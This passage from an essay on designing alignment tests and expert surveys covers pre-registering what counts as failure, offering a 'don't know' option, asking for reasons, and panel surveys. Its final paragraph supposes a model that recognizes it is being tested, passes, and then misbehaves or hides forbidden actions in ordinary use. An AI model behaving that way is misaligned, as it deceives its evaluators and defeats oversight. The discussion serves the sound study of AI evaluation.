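The auditor has to write down what counts as a failure before the test begins. If nobody has recorded the intention, almost any bad outcome can count as "unintended." In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called the system aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged by results could go back and call it misaligned.

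The option "I don't know enough to say" separates people who are unsure from people who think the chances are even. CaML's 2026 polls had no such option, and CaML acknowledges that it can't tell informed respondents with a middling view from those who chose the midpoint because they had no opinion. The PhilPapers Survey let people say they were "insufficiently familiar" with an issue and excluded those answers from its main percentages.

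Asking respondents for their reasons would help readers see what kind of disagreement a survey has found. Two people might both answer 20%, one because models often break rules and the other because 1,000 week-long tasks leave a lot of room for honest mistakes. One of CaML's respondents wrote that a question about progress on preventing extreme suffering "depends a lot on how good progress is defined", which explains more than a vote near the middle of the scale would have.

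The survey team should also ask the same people the question every six months until the test, so that newcomers' views aren't mistaken for changes of mind. In the PhilPapers Survey, answers from comparable departments shifted between 2009 and 2020 toward the view that some knowledge doesn't depend on experience, while the individuals who answered both times moved slightly away from it. Much of the difference came from younger philosophers who hadn't taken the first survey.

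The rewritten question covers less than the original. A model could pass because it recognizes the test and then misbehave in ordinary use, and a good result in 2028 would be weak evidence about systems far more capable than people. To address the first problem, a survey could include a follow-up question on the probability that, by the end of 2030, someone publishes evidence that one of the tested models had been hiding forbidden actions. People can check that too, but a lack of published evidence wouldn't show that the models had hidden nothing.
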